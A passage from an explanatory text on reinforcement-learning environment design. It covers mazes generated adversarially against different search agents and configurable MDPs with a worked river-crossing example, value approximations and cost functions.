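| Agent | Mazes the generator produced |
|---|---|
| Always takes the shortest route | One long, narrow path without forks |
| Searches depth-first, backtracking from dead ends | Large open areas with a single entrance, where it visits every cell twice |
| Keeps a wall on its right | Highly symmetrical, zigzag walls |
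| Neural network with limited capacity and training | Many forks |

The generator adapted to each agent's weakness. But the experiments didn't compare it with another search method, such as the genetic algorithms that game designers already used, or test any maze on an agent other than the one it was generated for. An open area that traps a depth-first searcher would hardly delay an agent that knows the shortest route. A designer whose game has many kinds of player would need to train the generator against a mixture of them and test the resulting environments on players not used in training.

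### Environments that change from episode to episode

So far the designer has looked for one design to keep. In their October 2025 paper on two-level configurable MDPs, Lu and colleagues instead plan a sequence of changes whose results may be uncertain. In one example, a robot has to cross a fast river and can place stepping stones, but the current may wash them away.

In the upper-level MDP, the current state is the lower level's whole transition model $p$. A model-changing action $b$ leads to a new model $p'$ with probability $q(p' \mid p, b)$, and the upper-level reward is

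$$R(p,b) = \sum_{p'} q(p' \mid p, b)\, \max_\pi V^{\pi,p'} - C(p,b)$$

where $C$ is the cost of the change. The robot makes these changes for its own benefit, so the two levels share one interest.

Suppose crossing the river is worth 2 per episode without stones and 5 with them. Each attempt to place the stones subtracts 4 from the reward and works half the time. Once placed, the stones stay for good. An attempt has an expected immediate reward of $0.5 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 2 - 4 = -0.5$, compared with 2 for doing nothing, so a designer who considered only the next episode would never try. But if each episode counts for 0.9 as much as the one before, doing nothing forever is worth 20, and trying until the stones hold is worth 40.

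This method needs a finite list of transition models and the best policy for each, so it doesn't solve the problem of size. For continuous changes, Lu and colleagues consider an environment that also changes by itself, like a road that deteriorates without maintenance, and limit the total cost of the agent's changes. They replace the value function with a linear approximation, so choosing the changes becomes a convex problem that standard software can solve.

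The approximation is accurate only for small changes. Suppose an agent is one step from a reward of 1, each attempt to move succeeds with probability 0.5, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Its value is 0.818. Raising the probability to 0.55 increases the value to 0.832, close to the approximation's 0.833. Raising it to 0.8 increases the value to 0.878, but the approximation gives 0.907, which is more than the 0.9 the agent would get if it never failed.

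Lu and colleagues' cost function discourages such large changes because it grows exponentially. If changing a probability by $z$ has a cost of $e^{10z} - 1$, a change of 0.05 has a cost of 0.65 and a change of 0.3 has a cost of 19. When a large change has a low cost, as closing a road does, the designer would have to recalculate the true values after each step.
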